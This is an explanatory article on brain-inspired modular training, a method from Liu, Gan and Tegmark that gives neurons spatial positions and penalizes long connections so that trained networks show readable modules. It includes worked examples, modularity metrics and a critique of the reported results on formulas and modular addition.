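# Brain-inspired modular training and wiring-length penalties for interpretable neural networks

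## Why trained networks are hard to read, and why wiring cost might help

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) trains a neural network so that a person can see its structure in a drawing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023). The method gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections during training, so that strongly connected neurons end up side by side in visible groups. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a network produce its output. The first tests used small problems such as short formulas, arithmetic and handwritten digits, and Liu and colleagues named large models for vision, language and science as an ambitious next step. The main question about this line of work is whether the method can be extended to such models, and how much accuracy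 would be lost and computation needed in doing so.

### What there is to read

The standard fully connected network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of neurons. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every incoming value by a number called the connection's weight, then adds up the products and its own constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the network's output.

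Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure rewards a network that a person can understand. Even a modest MLP with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 89,400 weights, too many to tell apart in a drawing.

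Engineers often add a penalty on the weights to the loss. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes weights towards zero equally strongly whatever their size, so a weight that helps the task too little to offset its penalty shrinks to zero. The L2 penalty uses squares instead, and its push weakens as a weight gets smaller, which leaves many weights small but nonzero. L1 therefore gives a sparser network with fewer connections to trace.

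Most interpretability research starts from a trained network and looks for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. The basic test is ablation, which means removing or freezing a part and measuring what gets worse. Weights alone are an unreliable measure of importance. A neuron with large outgoing weights may matter little because its effects cancel in the next layer, or because its activation hardly changes between inputs. Ablation avoids this mistake, but it can miss parts that matter, because when two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing.

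Superposition makes networks even harder to read. A network can store more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. For instance, two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own combination of activations, like three arrows on a page at 120 degrees to one another. Later layers can tell the features apart as long as they seldom occur together. But a researcher who watches one of the two neurons will see it react to several features and may find no sensible description of what it does. A drawing of the connections does not solve this, because it shows only a signal's route, and someone still has to work out what the signal means.

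Interpretability by design instead means training or building the network so that people can understand it from the start. In the first preprint, Liu and colleagues offered directly visible modules as a complement to three existing methods: probes (small models that test whether some piece of information is present in the activations), interventions such as ablation, and inspecting all the weights. Weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained with nearly all their weights at exactly zero, share the aim but have no spatial layout. Interpretability by design constrains training, which may reduce the network's performance, whereas analyzing a network after training leaves its performance unchanged.

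### Neurons have no natural order

One reason why an ordinary network looks like a tangle is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with a single input x, three hidden ReLU neurons without biases, and a single output that adds up what it receives. For x = 2:

| Neuron | Weight in | Activation | Weight out | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
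| b | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| c | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 8 and the absolute weights sum to 11.5. If the neurons are reordered as c, a, b, each keeping its own weights, both numbers stay the same, and so does the L2 penalty. By the same reasoning, the output is unchanged for every other input. Three neurons allow six such orders and a layer of 100 allows more than 10^157, all equivalent for training. Because of this permutation symmetry, gradient descent does not favor orders in which related neurons sit together.

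Penalizing distance breaks the tie. Suppose the three neurons sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line, with the input and output both at position 0. The penalty is the sum of each connection's absolute weight times the sideways distance it covers. The order a, b, c has a penalty of 12.5. The order c, a, b has a penalty of 9, the lowest of the six, because the neuron with the heaviest connections sits closest to the input and output.

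Liu and colleagues conjecture that permutation symmetry explains why artificial networks are less modular than brains. It can only be part of the explanation, because it accounts for modules that are scattered across the drawing of a network but not for networks that have no separate modules. A good sorting program could recover the scattered modules.

Ordinary training seems to produce such networks. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 units on a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Four separate pathways would have solved the task, but the trained network mixed the inputs and later unmixed them. By their analysis, an L2 penalty should not help, because it stays the same under a much larger set of transformations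 than reordering neurons. For example, replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.71 leaves the sum of squares at about 1, so L2 does not penalise mixing. The same change raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to about 1.41, which is a reason to expect an L1 penalty to help more.

In their experiments, random noise that grew with each neuron's activity did separate the network into modules. This method involved no geometry, so penalizing wiring length is not the only way to produce modules. In small networks, stronger noise made the modules more distinct but also raised the test error.

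### Putting a number on modularity

"It looks modular" is weak evidence, and most of the work on this subject leans on a score called Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, treated modularity as a quality that one can compute for any division of a network into groups and then maximise over the divisions. With the core term as *Multiway spectral community detection in networks* (2015) writes it, the formula is

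$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

Here A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 if not, d_i is the number of connections at node i, and m is the number of connections in the network. The last factor is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction d_i d_j / 2m is the expected number of connections between i and j if connections were placed at random while each node kept the same number of them. Q is therefore the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For a neural network, A_ij can be the absolute weight of the connection instead of 1.

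Two unconnected triangles, for example, have six nodes and six connections. If each triangle is a group, all the connections fall inside groups, a share of 1. The share expected by chance is 0.5, because each triangle has half of the connection ends. So Q = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as it does for any two equal halves with no connections between them. Adding one connection between the triangles lowers the score of this division to 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one group gives a score of 0.

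Q also rises when a network simply becomes sparser. A network cut down to ten isolated connections, each joining its own pair of nodes, scores 0.9 under the best division, though nobody would call it well organised. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that random graphs have modularity through chance fluctuations alone, and argued that any claim of significance has to allow for this. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the best score of a random graph scales with the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is the number of connections at a node. That ratio is 0.1 if every node has 100 connections and 0.5 if every node has four, so removing connections could by itself raise Q about fivefold.

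This matters for BIMT because its penalty both removes and shortens connections. Liu and colleagues compare their networks with ones trained under a plain L1 penalty, which is fairer than a comparison with no penalty. However, the two penalties may leave different numbers of connections.

Shuffling a network's weights provides a better control. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) divided trained networks into twelve clusters and measured the connection weight running between clusters, relative to all the weight attached to each cluster. This measure is called the normalised cut. Unlike Q, it is low when clusters are clear. The study then shuffled the weights within each layer fifty times, repeating the measurement each time. A shuffled copy has the same weights and the same sparsity, so if the original has a lower normalised cut, the difference must come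 from how its weights are arranged.

By this test, ordinary networks already have some structure. MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on images of digits and of clothing, were more clustered than at the start of training in nearly every condition. Networks trained with dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) or pruning (removing small weights) were often more clustered than all fifty of their shuffled versions. Several large image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of 100. The results for L1, a penalty on weights, were less encouraging. Before pruning, L1 improved the raw measure but made the networks less clustered relative to their shuffles, so some of the apparent gain came from the distribution of weights.

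The structure is also weak. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that study, five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

Even a Q that survives such controls describes only the wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modular wiring guarantees that the modules specialise in different functions, and found that in general it does not. A clean picture of the wiring is therefore a good starting point for ablation experiments, but not sufficient evidence of functional specialisation.

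### Short wires in brains and in evolved networks

A neuron sends its signal to other cells along a fibre called an axon. A longer axon uses more energy, takes up more of the brain's volume and delivers the signal later. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, add that connections also take resources to build and maintain, and cite several studies in which nervous systems appear to keep their total wiring length near a minimum. They trace the suspicion that modules are a side effect of keeping wiring short back to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, in 1899.

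A related property is locality, meaning that strong connections run between neurons placed close together. Hammerstrom (1988), in *A Connectivity Analysis of a Class of Simple Associative Neural Networks*, observed that biological neural networks have a great deal of locality and most artificial models have little. He was concerned with hardware, where a network with a billion connections needs short ones.

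Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, simulated networks that learned under a bias towards short-range connections. The networks tended to split a task into subtasks, and their units came to respond to small regions of the input, in layouts that resembled the maps in sensory areas of the brain. These results include most of what BIMT aimed for three decades later, although Jacobs and Jordan's purpose was to explain how modular brains develop.

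Clune and colleagues note that a later study by John Bullinaria, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, failed to reproduce the finding with other learning algorithms. His subsequent review is more mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* reports that simulated evolution favoured modular networks when training minimised squared error and non-modular ones when it minimised cross-entropy, another standard loss. It also describes simulations of growing neural tissue in which no modules appeared until the experimenters limited connection length and moved the outputs of the two tasks well apart. As Bullinaria cautions, a modular network under a length limit may be an efficient design, or merely the best one available to a network that cannot use long wires.

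Clune and colleagues then ran the experiment that BIMT's inventors cite as an inspiration. They evolved networks instead of training them with gradient descent. A population of 1,000 networks, each with at most 23 nodes, mutated and competed for 25,000 generations. Each network received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to determine whether both the left and right halves contained an object. In one set of 50 runs, selection was based on performance alone. The other set also favoured low connection cost, measured as the sum of squared connection lengths, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

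The median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the others. This split is evidence about the modules' function, which Q alone does not provide. The median network with the cost answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the median network without it. When the question changed from "both sides" to "either side", the networks with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to reach perfect answers again, while the others needed 65.

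In one control experiment, penalizing the number of connections regardless of their length gave much the same results. In another, the connection cost raised Q even on a problem with no separable parts, though by less. Both findings suggest that much of the modularity came from limiting connections in general, and that penalizing length was not essential. If the same holds under gradient descent, an ordinary L1 penalty should already produce some modularity, and penalizing distance would mainly help by putting the modules where a person can see them. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, later found that networks under a connection cost also arranged their modules in a hierarchy, whereas networks without the cost did not, even on hierarchical tasks.

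Low connection cost does not always bring a high Q. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, to predict a chaotic system. Average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29, while average Q stayed within 0.002 of zero. This is weak evidence against Clune and colleagues, because selection acted on five general settings, such as network size and connections per node, and the individual connections remained random. Evolution could make the networks sparser but could not sort their connections into groups. The result does show that connection cost and modularity are separate quantities, and that the search must be able to move individual connections if lowering cost is to lead to modularity.

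Gradient descent can do that because it adjusts every weight separately. Liu and colleagues claim to be the first to combine the minimum-connection-cost idea with gradient descent for interpretability. The qualifier "for interpretability" matters because Jacobs and Jordan had already combined the two in 1992. Liu and colleagues penalize each connection by its length times its absolute weight, so the L1 penalty is the special case in which all lengths are equal.

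## How brain-inspired modular training works

Neurons in an ordinary network have no positions, so their connections have no length to penalize. BIMT therefore assigns each neuron a position on a flat sheet before training starts. It adds the penalty on connection length to the loss, and about every 200 steps it swaps pairs of neurons where that shortens the wiring.

### Giving each neuron a position

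Take a fully connected network whose layers of neurons run from 0 (the inputs) to L (the outputs), with n_i neurons in layer i. BIMT puts neuron j of layer i at

$$r_{ij} = \left(\frac{A\,j}{n_i},\; i\,y_*\right)$$

The first coordinate is the horizontal position and the second is the height. A is the width of the whole drawing, and y* is the gap between adjacent layers. Every layer spans the same width however many neurons it has. With A = 2, a layer of four neurons has them at positions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, while a layer of 20 has one every 0.1.

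The length of the connection from neuron j in layer i − 1 to neuron k in layer i is the sideways distance plus the gap:

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_*$$

This is distance measured along a grid of streets, though straight-line distance would also work. The formula comes from the December 2023 journal version. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues mistakenly multiplied the sideways distance by A a second time, although the positions already include it. With A = 2, this doubles every sideways distance.

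The gap y* gives every connection a positive length, so the length penalty applies to all of them. If y* were zero, a connection running straight up would have no length, and the penalty would not help remove it.

The user chooses the geometry, which can be any space with a measure of distance. For images, Liu and colleagues laid out each layer as a two-dimensional grid and stacked the grids in three dimensions, so that neighbouring pixels stayed neighbours. That choice draws on knowledge about images, and they list the need for such knowledge as a limitation of the method. They add that it may be an advantage in neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain.

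### The loss

With positions in place, the training loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,k} y_*\,|b_{ik}|\right)$$

The prediction loss ℓ_pred measures errors on the task. The first sum is the connection cost, and the second penalizes each bias b as if it were a connection running straight up. The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

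When Clune and colleagues evolved networks, they penalized each connection by its squared length, regardless of its weight. This suits evolution because a single mutation can delete a connection. Gradient descent requires a penalty that changes gradually with the weight, and multiplying a connection's length by its absolute weight gives such a penalty.

The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a constant strength of λ times the connection's length. If λ = 0.01 and y* = 0.1, the push is 0.001 for a connection running straight up and 0.011 for one that also covers a sideways distance of 1. A weight stays away from zero only if the prediction loss pushes it back equally hard. The longer connection must therefore reduce the prediction error eleven times as much, per unit of weight, to keep a nonzero weight.

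If A = 0, all neurons in a layer sit at the same point, every length equals y*, and the penalty is plain L1. If A is greater than 0, the penalty also encourages locality. Multiplying A and y* by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so only two of the three parameters are independent. The ratio of A to y* sets how strongly the penalty favors locality relative to sparsity. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, which Liu and colleagues used for short formulas, the penalty on the longest connections is up to about 21 times that on the shortest. With y* = 0.5, which they used for larger networks, the factor is at most five.

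This loss has no term for modularity. A network can have short wires without having separate modules, for example if every neuron connects only to the three nearest neurons in the next layer. In the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s Ziming Liu*, Liu said he was "a little bit worried that locality is not exactly modularity". He had considered adding a modularity measure from graph theory to the loss, but was sceptical because it seemed more of an engineering trick. Training does not directly maximize the modularity measure Q, so Q can serve as a separate check on BIMT's networks.

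### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps, so it cannot directly move a neuron to a new position. Suppose a hidden neuron on the far left performs a computation that would need shorter connections on the far right. To relocate the computation, training would have to build up another neuron on the right, whose weights the penalty has already driven to near zero. While that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both of some small size ε, its effect on the output is only about ε², because the signal passes through both. The penalty on those weights is proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the penalty outweighs any benefit, so the first steps towards the better layout raise the total loss, and gradient descent does not take them. Long connections can therefore survive even when a layout with a lower penalty exists.

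Liu ran into the problem when he trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the drawing of the network looked like a flattened double helix, with strands that crossed and then crossed back. He thought of making the neurons' positions trainable, an idea later used in spatial networks. His supervisor, Tegmark, suggested a simpler approach, swapping neurons.

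A swap exchanges two neurons in the same layer, together with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights. The network's output and prediction loss stay the same because of permutation symmetry, but the connection cost can change.

The smallest case has two layers of two neurons, at positions 1 and 2 in each layer, with y* = 0.1. The lower neuron at position 1 connects to the upper neuron at position 2, and the lower neuron at position 2 connects to the upper neuron at position 1. Both weights are 1, and there are no other connections. Swapping the two upper neurons uncrosses the wires:

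| | Length of each connection | Connection cost | Plain L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| After the swap | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The plain L1 penalty, taken here as the sum of the absolute weights, gives no reason to prefer either drawing.

In the interview, Liu used much the same example of a network that receives x and y and has to return y and x. If the outputs had to keep their places, no change to the weights could remove the crossing. BIMT avoids this by letting input and output neurons swap places too, unless the user forbids it. The final order of the inputs can then show which variables the network uses together, because these tend to end up side by side.

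A swap can also improve accuracy later in training. A useful weight on a long connection carries a heavy penalty, which holds it below its best value. A swap that shortens the connection reduces the penalty, so the weight can grow. According to Liu, swapping lowered the training loss on some tasks, while on others it mostly made the pictures of the network tidier.

### Which neurons to swap, and at what expense

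Trying every order of a layer would take far too long. BIMT instead gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_p |w_{ipj}| + \sum_q |w_{i+1,jq}|$$

Weights don't reliably show how much a neuron contributes to the output, but they are good enough for this score, which is only used to find neurons whose position makes a large difference to the wiring.

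Every S training steps, BIMT picks the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer. For each of these neurons, it computes how swapping it with each other neuron in the layer would change the connection cost. It then makes the swap that lowers the cost most, or leaves the neuron in place if no swap lowers it.

Liu and colleagues give the computation for one round as O(nkL), where n is the number of neurons in a layer, k the number of important neurons and L the number of layers. With 100 neurons in a layer and k = 30, a round compares 2,970 candidate swaps per layer, somewhat fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs. The reduction is much larger in a layer of 10,000 neurons, with about 300,000 candidates against 50 million pairs. However, evaluating each candidate requires adding up all the connections of both neurons, and neurons in wider networks have more connections. If k stays the same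 and all the layers widen together, the computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the width, faster than O(nkL) suggests.

Running the swaps only once every 200 steps spreads out their computation but does not eliminate it. The length penalty also takes more computation than plain L1, as Nainani notes in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In the published review record for Liu and colleagues' paper, a journal referee doubted that the embedding and swapping procedure would scale to larger networks.

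Swaps also cannot always undo a tangle. Liu and colleagues concede that because swapping works layer by layer, it cannot resolve global topological problems. In a small version of the double helix, two strands run through four layers of two neurons, again at positions 1 and 2, with all weights equal to 1 and the inputs and outputs held in place. The strands cross between the first two layers, run straight between the middle two, and cross back between the last two. The connection cost is 2.2 + 0.2 + 2.2 = 4.6.

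Swapping the neurons in one hidden layer moves a crossing into the gap between the two hidden layers and leaves the wiring-length penalty at 4.6. BIMT makes only swaps that lower the penalty, so it stops there. Swapping the neurons in both hidden layers together would lower the penalty to 0.6, but BIMT swaps neurons in only one layer at a time.

BIMT can sometimes undo the tangle if the weights are unequal. If the middle connections have weights of 0.5, the cost starts at 4.5. The first swap lowers it to 3.5 by moving the crossing to the weaker connections, and the second lowers it to 0.5. If the middle connections are the stronger ones, the first swap would raise the cost, so the tangle stays. Whether BIMT can undo a tangle therefore depends on the weights at that point in training.

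It is unclear when during training the swaps matter most. Liu said on the podcast that he hoped to apply BIMT to language models that had already been trained, which would require late swaps to be effective. When the interviewer suggested that early swaps might matter more, Liu tended to agree. He conjectured that a network settles on one of many possible solutions near the start of training, and that later swaps can do little to change it. If he is right, BIMT would be harder to apply to an existing model than to a new one.

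### The penalty over a training run

Liu and colleagues kept A at 2 and S at 200 in all their main experiments. They varied the other settings by task, and changed λ in the course of most runs:

| Task | λ | y* | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formulas | 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.001 (5,000, 10,000 and 5,000 steps) | 0.1 | 6 |
| Separating two crescents of points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Modular addition, and combining permutations of four objects | 0.1, then 1, then 0.1 (5,000, 10,000 and 5,000 steps) | 0.5 | 30 |
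| Linear regression by a small transformer, and handwritten digits | 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 0.3 (10,000 steps each) | 0.5 | 30 |

The penalty probably starts weak so that the network can fit the data before it loses most of its connections. The strong penalty in the middle phase then removes connections that are unnecessary for the task.

The weaker penalty at the end offsets a side effect of L1, which shrinks useful weights along with useless ones. Suppose a weight's best value is 1 and the prediction loss near that value is ½(w − 1)². A constant push of 0.1 from the penalty holds the weight at 0.9. Reducing the push to 0.01 lets the weight recover to 0.99, while weights that have already reached zero mostly stay there, for the same reason that a silenced neuron is hard to revive. The transformer and digit runs ended at their highest λ, without this recovery phase, which may have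 lowered their accuracy somewhat.

The values of λ are not comparable between tasks. Prediction loss has different units for formulas and for classification, so a λ of 1 in one experiment need not be a stronger penalty than 0.01 in another. Within a task, λ trades accuracy against sparsity. At zero, the penalty does nothing to make the network sparse, and at a very large value, all the weights vanish and the predictions are useless. Liu described the choice as movement along a frontier with no single best point. He had not tried smaller values for the formulas, but expected them to leave a few more neurons and give better predictions.

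Searching for a good λ took little compute at this size. Liu ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor. Runs took under a minute for a formula, about 20 minutes for modular addition, and between one and two hours for the transformer. Liu published the code as *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)* under the GitHub account KindXiaoming, with a separate notebook for each example. Extending the method to a large model would require searching over λ, A, k, S and a schedule, with a full training run for each trial.

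### How to read a connectivity graph

Liu and colleagues present nearly all their results as connectivity graphs. Each neuron appears at its assigned position, and each weight is a line, blue if positive and red if negative. The line's thickness is proportional to the absolute weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the same layer.

This scaling keeps every layer visible, but line thickness is comparable only within a layer. If the largest weight is 5 in one layer and 0.5 in the next, a weight of 0.5 gets a line at a tenth of full thickness in the first layer and at full thickness in the second.

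BIMT graphs draw every weight, but most of a graph looks empty because the lines for small weights are too thin to see, which could mislead a reader. In a layer with one weight of 10 and 99 weights of 0.1, only one line would be visible, although the other weights add up to 9.9 and could together have a substantial effect.

Liu told the interviewer that he checked for this by setting the small weights in the formula networks to zero, and the output did not change. A connectivity graph needs this kind of ablation, which removes everything the drawing appears to leave out, before anyone treats it as a complete account of a network. The ablation is easy to run on a small network. A large network may have too many important connections to draw, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs are useful only for small networks.

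### Five ways to train the same network

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Liu and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers in five different ways. The network received four numbers and had to produce two:

$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$$

Both outputs need the same two products, so an efficient network would compute each product once, then add and subtract them. The inputs start in a row with x1 and x4 at opposite ends and x2 and x3 between them, so the wires for one product have to reach around those for the other unless the inputs can move.

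Ordinary ("vanilla") training left a dense, tangled network. A plain L1 penalty made the network reasonably sparse, but Liu and colleagues judged it neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. Adding the length term without swaps (L1 plus local) made the drawing of the network fairly easy to read, although some long connections remained where gradient descent had got stuck. The drawing was also fairly readable for L1 plus swap, in which gradient descent used the plain L1 penalty but swaps were still chosen to reduce the length-weighted cost. Full BIMT gave the simplest drawing, with two parallel modules visible. Judging by the formula, each module seems to handle one of the products.

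Of the three methods Liu and colleagues rank, vanilla training had the lowest test loss, followed by BIMT and then L1 alone. They described the gap between BIMT and vanilla training as small in the preprint and moderate in the journal version. BIMT's advantage over L1 alone is more surprising, since BIMT adds a constraint. One explanation is that the length term concentrates the penalty on connections the network can do without and penalizes short ones less. But the ranking comes from one small regression problem, so it is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on others.

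The preprint compares the same five networks more exactly. Liu and colleagues sorted each network's weights and biases by size, set those below a threshold to zero, and measured the test loss. They raised the threshold step by step to get a curve of test loss against the number of parameters left. A better method reaches a low loss with fewer parameters. BIMT and L1 plus local had the best curves, ahead of plain L1, the standard choice for pruning.

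On this problem, the swaps mainly made the network easier to read and did not clearly improve pruning. This would be expected for L1 plus swap, because neuron positions affect neither the loss nor its gradient under a plain L1 penalty. A swap therefore changes only the diagram, provided that the optimizer's running averages for each weight move with the neuron. The length penalty accounted for most of the reduction in network size because it changes which weights survive. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and a third neuron uses it. Plain L1 gives two weights of 0.5 the same penalty as a single weight of 1, so it doesn't favor dropping either connection. If the connections differ in length, the penalty is lowest when the whole weight is on the shorter one, and the other can be removed.

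Comparisons with plain L1 need caution because two penalties with the same λ are not necessarily equally strong. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the average connection between two wide layers has a length of about 0.77. Setting A to zero, as in plain L1, makes every length 0.1, so the penalty on a typical weight falls to about an eighth unless the experimenter raises λ to compensate. A stronger penalty generally gives a sparser network and a worse fit, even if it does not depend on length. The pruning curves reduce this problem by comparing test losses at the same number of parameters, but they do not remove it, because the strength of the penalty also affects the weights that remain. Isolating the effect of length would require training L1 networks over a range of λ and comparing BIMT with the best of them.

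The same difficulty arises in explaining why BIMT lowers performance. When another referee questioned the usefulness of a technique with this drawback, Liu and colleagues replied that BIMT encourages sparsity and modularity together, so it was unclear whether the loss came from sparsity or solely from modularity.

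## Reading networks trained on formulas and group arithmetic

Short formulas and small arithmetic problems are a good first test of BIMT because a reader can work out beforehand what a sensible network should compute, then look for it in the drawing. The drawings of the formula networks match these expectations fairly well. The drawings of the arithmetic networks are just as tidy, but some of Liu and colleagues' explanations of them do not hold up.

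### Three formulas

Liu and colleagues trained networks on formulas with three kinds of structure, using inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1.

The independence example has two outputs with no inputs in common: y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. After training with BIMT, the network split into two separate parts, one connected only to x₁ and x₃ and the other only to x₂ and x₄. This is the clearest success of the three. Someone with the data but not the formula could see from the graph which inputs matter for each output.

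In the feature-sharing example, the outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². An efficient network would compute each square once and reuse it. One hidden layer of the trained network had three active neurons, one for each square.

The compositionality example is the distance formula y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), where a network has to compute the sum under the root before taking the root. One hidden layer had a single active neuron, and its activation closely followed that sum. The graph alone shows only that everything passes through one neuron, so Liu and colleagues had to compare the neuron's activation with the formula to find out what it computes.

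It may seem odd that so few neurons can compute a square. The explanation lies in the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, which these networks apply at each neuron:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x}{2}\tanh\frac{x}{2}$$

The first term on the right is a straight line. The second is a symmetric bowl, close to x²/4 near zero. Subtracting a suitable straight line from a SiLU therefore leaves something close to a square. From the weights of the independence network, Liu and colleagues worked out the approximation

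$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

The feature-sharing network used three neurons for each square:

$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,\sigma\big[1.41\,\sigma(2.64x) + 1.99\,\sigma(-1.80x+0.05)\big]$$

One of the two inner neurons responds mainly to positive x and the other mainly to negative x. Their sum is roughly V-shaped, and the outer neuron bends the V into a parabola. Putting numbers into the two formulas gives:

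| x | x² | First approximation | Second approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The networks are thus simple enough to write out by hand, but they are less accurate than ordinary ones. These are the average losses over five random seeds (five different random starting points):

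| Formula | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Feature sharing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Compositionality | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

BIMT's loss is about seven times that of ordinary training for feature sharing and about eleven times for compositionality. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error grows by less, from about 0.003 to 0.009 for feature sharing and from 0.011 to 0.036 for compositionality. Errors this small hardly matter for discovering a formula's structure, since the distance in the third example can be as large as 2.8, but they would matter for using the network as an accurate substitute for the formula. Plain L1 came much closer to ordinary training on both formulas, although its penalty may also have had a weaker effect.

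Liu and colleagues picked these formulas because they have modular structure. They did not include a formula without separable parts, which would have shown whether BIMT produces modules even when the formula has none. It might, because Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost raised Q in evolved networks even on a problem that could not be split up.

BIMT also simplified a small classifier for the two-moon task, which is to separate points that lie in two interlocking crescents. The trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy with only six useful hidden neurons. During training, it first fitted the data, then lost connections evenly on both sides, and finally disconnected one of its two outputs. It could still classify the points with one output because the predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two. Liu and colleagues found that every remaining weight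 was necessary, since setting any one of them to zero made the network misclassify some points.

### Addition on a clock with 59 hours

In modular addition with modulus 59, the network has to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. Liu and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs. Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of 32 adjustable values that starts out random. The two embeddings feed into an MLP with two hidden layers, which scores each of the 59 possible answers. The network predicts the answer with the highest score.

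Ordinary training, L1 and BIMT all reached 100 per cent accuracy. BIMT could still have hurt performance here, because a network can become less certain of its answers without getting any wrong.

The BIMT network looked like a tree with three roots, each a module that starts from a few embedding neurons. When plotted by their embedding values, the 59 numbers form a circle in module A, another circle in module B, and a three-dimensional bow tie in module C.

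Earlier studies of modular addition also found such rings, but only after using a statistical procedure to pick out the right combinations of neurons. In the BIMT network, the rings lie along individual neurons, so researchers can skip this step, which requires some idea of what to look for. Liu and colleagues attribute this alignment to the L1 penalty on the embeddings, which is plausible because L1, unlike L2, favours rings that occupy few neurons.

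### Do the modules vote?

Liu and colleagues then removed the modules one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 15.25 per cent without A, to 29.33 per cent without B and to 33.67 per cent without C. They concluded that the modules work together in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

These numbers do not fit majority voting. If each module picked one answer and the majority won, a network that was always right would need at least two of its three modules to be right on every pair of numbers. Removing one module would leave two that were either both right or split between a right and a wrong answer. Even if splits were decided at random, accuracy would be at least 50 per cent after any removal. Averaged over the three removals, it would be at least 67 per cent, because removing a wrong module does no harm. The measured average is 26 per cent, so this network needed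 all three modules, whereas error correction relies on having more copies than necessary.

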